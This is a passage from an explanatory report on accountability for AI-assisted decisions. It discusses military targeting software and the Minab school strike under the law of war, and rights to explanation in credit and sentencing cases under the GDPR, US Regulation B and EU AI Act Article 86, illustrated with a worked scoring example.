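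The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the conditions in international law and in the army's own rules. The officers' accounts of what happened in practice contradict this, and outsiders can't tell which version is accurate without records of what the analysts looked at and for how long. Both sides seem to accept that a score alone would not justify a strike.

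### What the law expects a commander to know

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions of the moment. Another article of the protocol requires them to presume, when in doubt, that a place such as a school is civilian. The US has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes the Article 57 rule as binding customary law.

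To meet this duty, a commander needs to know what the site is now, how recently someone confirmed it, and whether the software's recommendation adds any evidence to the record. The duty doesn't require the commander to understand how the software ranks targets. If staff can't tell whether the recommendation adds evidence, it is safest to assume that it adds none. The software's opacity is then a reason to check the target more, but not necessarily a reason to stop using the software.

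The Minab strike seems to fall well short of this standard. The school was a fixed building, the evidence was in unclassified satellite pictures, and Iran could not easily have stopped anyone from looking. Just Security concludes that a strike based on data so many years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty. The US could reply that its own reading of the law protects commanders who act in good faith on a reasonable belief, but that defence is weaker if the commanders had seen warnings that the data were old.

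The same warnings bear on whether the strike was a crime. Just Security's analysis does not discuss them. It finds no sign that anyone knew the building was a school, and considers a prosecution for dereliction of duty more realistic than one for a war crime. The UN mission accuses the US of recklessness, meaning that the US went ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. A general warning about old data is some evidence of recklessness, but a warning about this particular building would be much stronger evidence, and the reporting so far does not establish that commanders received one.

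### Whether a human decision is enough

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not list what the person must have checked. The Minab strike probably met this requirement. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, and Bloomberg describes Maven as informing a human decision. If they are right, having a person make the decision did not protect the school. A useful rule would also have to specify the checks, such as confirming that the site's use had been verified within the past year.

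Two proposals from 2026 focus on that person's skill. In one, Wood suggests that soldiers should be handlers of opaque systems, just as a dog handler can work with a dog without knowing how it recognises explosives. The comparison is helpful, but a dog responds to what is in front of it, while Maven may be repeating what someone typed into a database years ago. A handler also learns from mistakes, whereas targeting staff may find out the result of a strike late or never. According to Cohen, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews after Minab, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it.

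Training could make up for some of this. Trainers can test a detection dog by hiding a sample, and they could test targeting staff by giving old military labels to sites they know to be schools or clinics. If Maven recommends such sites in an exercise and nobody objects, the staff will learn before a war that outdated labels can get past both the system and the people checking it.

Wood and Rebera put more weight on practical judgment, a trained sense of what a situation requires that does not depend on inspecting the machine. This fits one part of the Minab story well, since a commander with good judgment who saw a warning about old data would have stopped to ask what had changed, even without any knowledge of Maven. It fits the reviewers less well, because they may have seen only a familiar compound with a military label, which would have given them no reason for doubt. And no one can exercise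 much judgment on each of a thousand targets in a day.

### The case for speed and consistency

Commanders have good reason to want fast software, because a missile launcher may move within minutes and finding it sooner may save their own people and the civilians it threatens. Software can also reduce the number of staff needed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in a 2024 study that, with Maven, about 20 people in one American army corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Software also applies the same criteria to every site, which tired analysts may fail to do.

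None of this applies strongly to the school, because it was not going to move and taking one doubtful building off the first day's list would have hardly affected the campaign. Consistency could even make matters worse, because software that treats every old record as current will repeat the mistake wherever a base has become a school. But a consistent mistake is easier to find. Once investigators know about Minab, they can search the database for every site with an equally old record, which they could not do with the lapses of 2,000 individual analysts.

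Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. But a lower error rate can still lead to more errors if the system is used more. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but triples the number of strikes, wrong strikes rise by half. There is also little public evidence of such an improvement in accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that nothing shows Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in deaths alone would not prove that Maven made targeting worse, since commanders may also have attacked more often or accepted greater risks. The public could judge the software's effect only if the military published how many strikes it made with and without it, and how many of each hit something other than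 what the planners believed was there.

Even accurate strikes may not achieve what a government wants from a war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems mostly serve to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A planner could understand every calculation behind a list of 1,000 targets and still not know whether hitting them would serve the government's aims.

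## Accounting for a decision to the person affected

A person turned down on the basis of a model's output usually knows much less about the decision than the operator or official who received that output. They can't run the model with a different input, and they may not know what data it used, or even that a model was involved. In some fields, they have a legal right to ask for reasons. An organisation can give true reasons only if it has kept a record of what happened in that case and can explain the record in plain words.

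### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on a credit assessment that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had produced automatically. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

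The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from telling her anything more. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that the firm's statement did not explain her score. The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had already done enough, so CK had to sue again.

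The Vienna court that heard the new case noticed that the firm's information contradicted the refusal. The score disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court's expert said that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to each fact and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said that the firm should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

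### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people can't properly give their view of an automated decision or contest it, as the GDPR entitles them to, without understanding the reasons for it. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step would not meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. Disclosing the overload network's 51 parameters would fail for the same reason. But the Court held that a company can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing.

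The Court said that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. It also held that if the Vienna court confirmed the two conflicting results, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. By requiring an explanation of what was "actually" applied, the Court ruled out a plausible account of some other calculation.

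CK has more difficulty checking whether an explanation is true. She has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, but that doesn't show her how the firm used them. The formula and other people's scores would help, but both may be confidential. The Court held that a firm claiming confidentiality must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that a country can't settle the question in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

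This division of work is sensible because an expert can test the formula in confidence while CK gets the result in plain words. It is also slow, as the Court gave its judgment more than five years after CK won a final ruling.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank still has the duty if a clerk just approves whatever the score suggests. If the clerk really weighs the score against other evidence, the right may not apply. The right could also change, because proposed amendments to the GDPR were still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

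### State v. Loomis

In the US, neither Eric Loomis nor the judge who sentenced him could find out how Loomis's answers had led to his COMPAS risk scores, because the tool's maker would not reveal how it weighted the facts. Wisconsin prosecutors had charged Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included the scores, which rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison for six years.

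In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal record used to produce the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges, among other things, that the weights are secret and that the scores are based on data about groups.

Loomis could have caught a wrong conviction date by checking the inputs, but he could not have learned from them how much his sex had affected the scores, which was one of his complaints. A judge who reads the warning learns that reasons are missing, but not what they are. The obstacle was probably secrecy rather than complexity, so confidential inspection could have let the court test the scores while protecting the maker from its competitors. The Court of Justice now requires such inspection when European firms claim a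 trade secret.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give specific principal reasons, so it can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. According to a 2023 circular from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

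A lender with a model that people cannot read must still give accurate reasons, even though the CFPB has withdrawn guidance on AI. In 2022 a CFPB circular told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that this circular was withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists the 2023 circular. But NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out that the withdrawals did not alter the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations.

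*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new Circular 2026-03. Its number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so lenders should find the official document before citing it. They can rely on Regulation B in any case.

Another change makes unfair models harder to challenge. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since 21 July 2026 the regulation has expressly excluded the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed one group more than others, even without intending to discriminate. A refusal letter is a poor substitute because it describes only one applicant and can't reveal a pattern. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records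 can act as proxies for unfair lending. It also notes that if an outside company's report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name that company.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

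### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

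Article 86 covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, essential services and law enforcement, except those in point 2, which are safety components of critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. But the postponement applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could reply that the provision classifying its system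 as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so customers have nothing to ask about yet. Until a court or regulator settles this, it is safer for the bank to answer.

### Power cuts and military strikes

Suppose the power company cuts off a district after an overload alarm. The alarm is probably a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent danger to people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes electricity supply among the areas where safety components are high-risk, and Article 86 excludes these components. If the alarm is not a safety component, Annex III does not list it under that heading. Either way, Article 86 gives customers no right to an explanation, and the GDPR is unlikely to help if the alarm uses only data about wind, demand and maintenance. But a job applicant whom the company's recruitment software ranked low could still use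 Article 86.

Customers have to go through other bodies. EU electricity law lets them complain to the national energy regulator about a grid operator's failure to meet its obligations, and a court can demand evidence if they sue for compensation. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, including a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but an evening without power would probably not qualify.

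The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the text, shows that the 2026 amendment left this exclusion in place. The people who can demand an account of a strike are mainly senior commanders, military investigators and prosecutors, and legislators. International investigators can publish findings but often can't compel a government to hand over its records. The families of those killed at Minab had even less power to make the US explain Maven's role. American law bars most claims for damages arising from combat.

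### One refusal with several correct reasons

Even a lender that wants to answer honestly has to choose which true reasons to give. Suppose it adds up points for three facts and lends to anyone with at least 100. An applicant gets 85:

| | Payment history | Existing debt | Time in current job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 25 | 30 | 30 | 85 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
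| Average of all applicants | 45 | 35 | 35 | 115 |

The official interpretation of Regulation B allows a lender to compare the applicant with either people who just passed or all applicants. The applicant's largest shortfall is 10 points for time in the job in the first comparison and 20 points for payment history in the second. Since this model only adds up points, the shortfalls are also the Shapley values for the two baselines.

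If paying off a credit card would earn the applicant 15 more points for existing debt, a counterfactual explanation would cite debt, even though the applicant scored as well on it as people who barely passed. All three explanations are correct, but only the counterfactual one identifies a change the applicant could make this month.

They don't meet the legal duties equally well:

| Duty | Attribution | Counterfactual explanation |
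|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Shows which data counted most, but may not show what would have changed the result | Could be enough for a credit profile, according to the Court of Justice |
| Regulation B | Suits a duty to name principal reasons | May name the easiest remedy instead of a principal reason |
| Colorado's law | Not enough, because the bank must show all the data | Not enough, for the same reason |
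| Article 86 | Explains the score but not its role in the decision | Has the same gap |

A lender that uses conditional Shapley values to attribute a decision could cite a fact that the model never used, which would break Regulation B. The safest answer for the applicant would give the main reasons, say what the lender compared the applicant with, and add one realistic change that would have led to approval. The lender should choose that comparison before it sees the case. Otherwise it could choose the one that produces the reason least likely to cause a dispute.

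### The records an organisation needs

A company can't reconstruct these answers from a model it has since retrained and data it has since updated. For each decision, it needs:

1. the exact data that the model received, where each item came from and when;
2. the version of the model, in a form that someone can run again;
3. the output, and the threshold or rule that turned it into a decision;
4. the name of anyone who reviewed it, what they saw, and their reasons for following or overruling the model;
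5. the explanation the person received, with the method and baseline behind it;
6. any correction or complaint, and what the company did about it.

A record of the exact assessment Dun & Bradstreet sent to the phone company would have shown at once whether it matched what the firm told CK. Article 86 makes the fourth item most important, because even a perfect account of the score doesn't show whether a person considered it.

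Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications and the information they used for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. The AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though that duty is among those postponed. Six months is too short for someone who learns of an error a year later. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a company should base the retention period on how long people have to complain or sue, and restrict who can see the records.

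### Whether these rights help

Supporters see an explanation as the first step towards other remedies. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says one is often needed to claim compensation or take legal action. The CFPB's 2023 circular argued that having to give reasons discourages discrimination, and that applicants can use the reasons to correct mistakes or improve their credit. CK's case partly supports this view, because the contradiction between her two results might never have come to light if she had not asked.

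The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy, because most people lack the time and expertise to use it and because it may give them a false sense of control. Regulation B offers some evidence for this. Its official interpretation lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason for denying credit without saying how it counted against the applicant, so a denial letter can be accurate and lawful but of little use to them.

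Article 86 is narrow, as an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc stresses. It matters only for the listed systems, and only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. But the GDPR often gives no such right when a person really weighs a model's advice before deciding, so Article 86 can matter for those decisions.

The effect of these rights depends on what companies do with the complaints. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them because of wrong data, and one person in ten asks for an explanation. Those requests will reveal about two of the 20 errors. If the lender corrects only those two files, the other 18 people stay refused, and an auditor checking a few hundred files at random would have found more errors. If the lender traces the two errors to a faulty data supplier and rechecks every file that used the supplier's data, it may find most of the rest.
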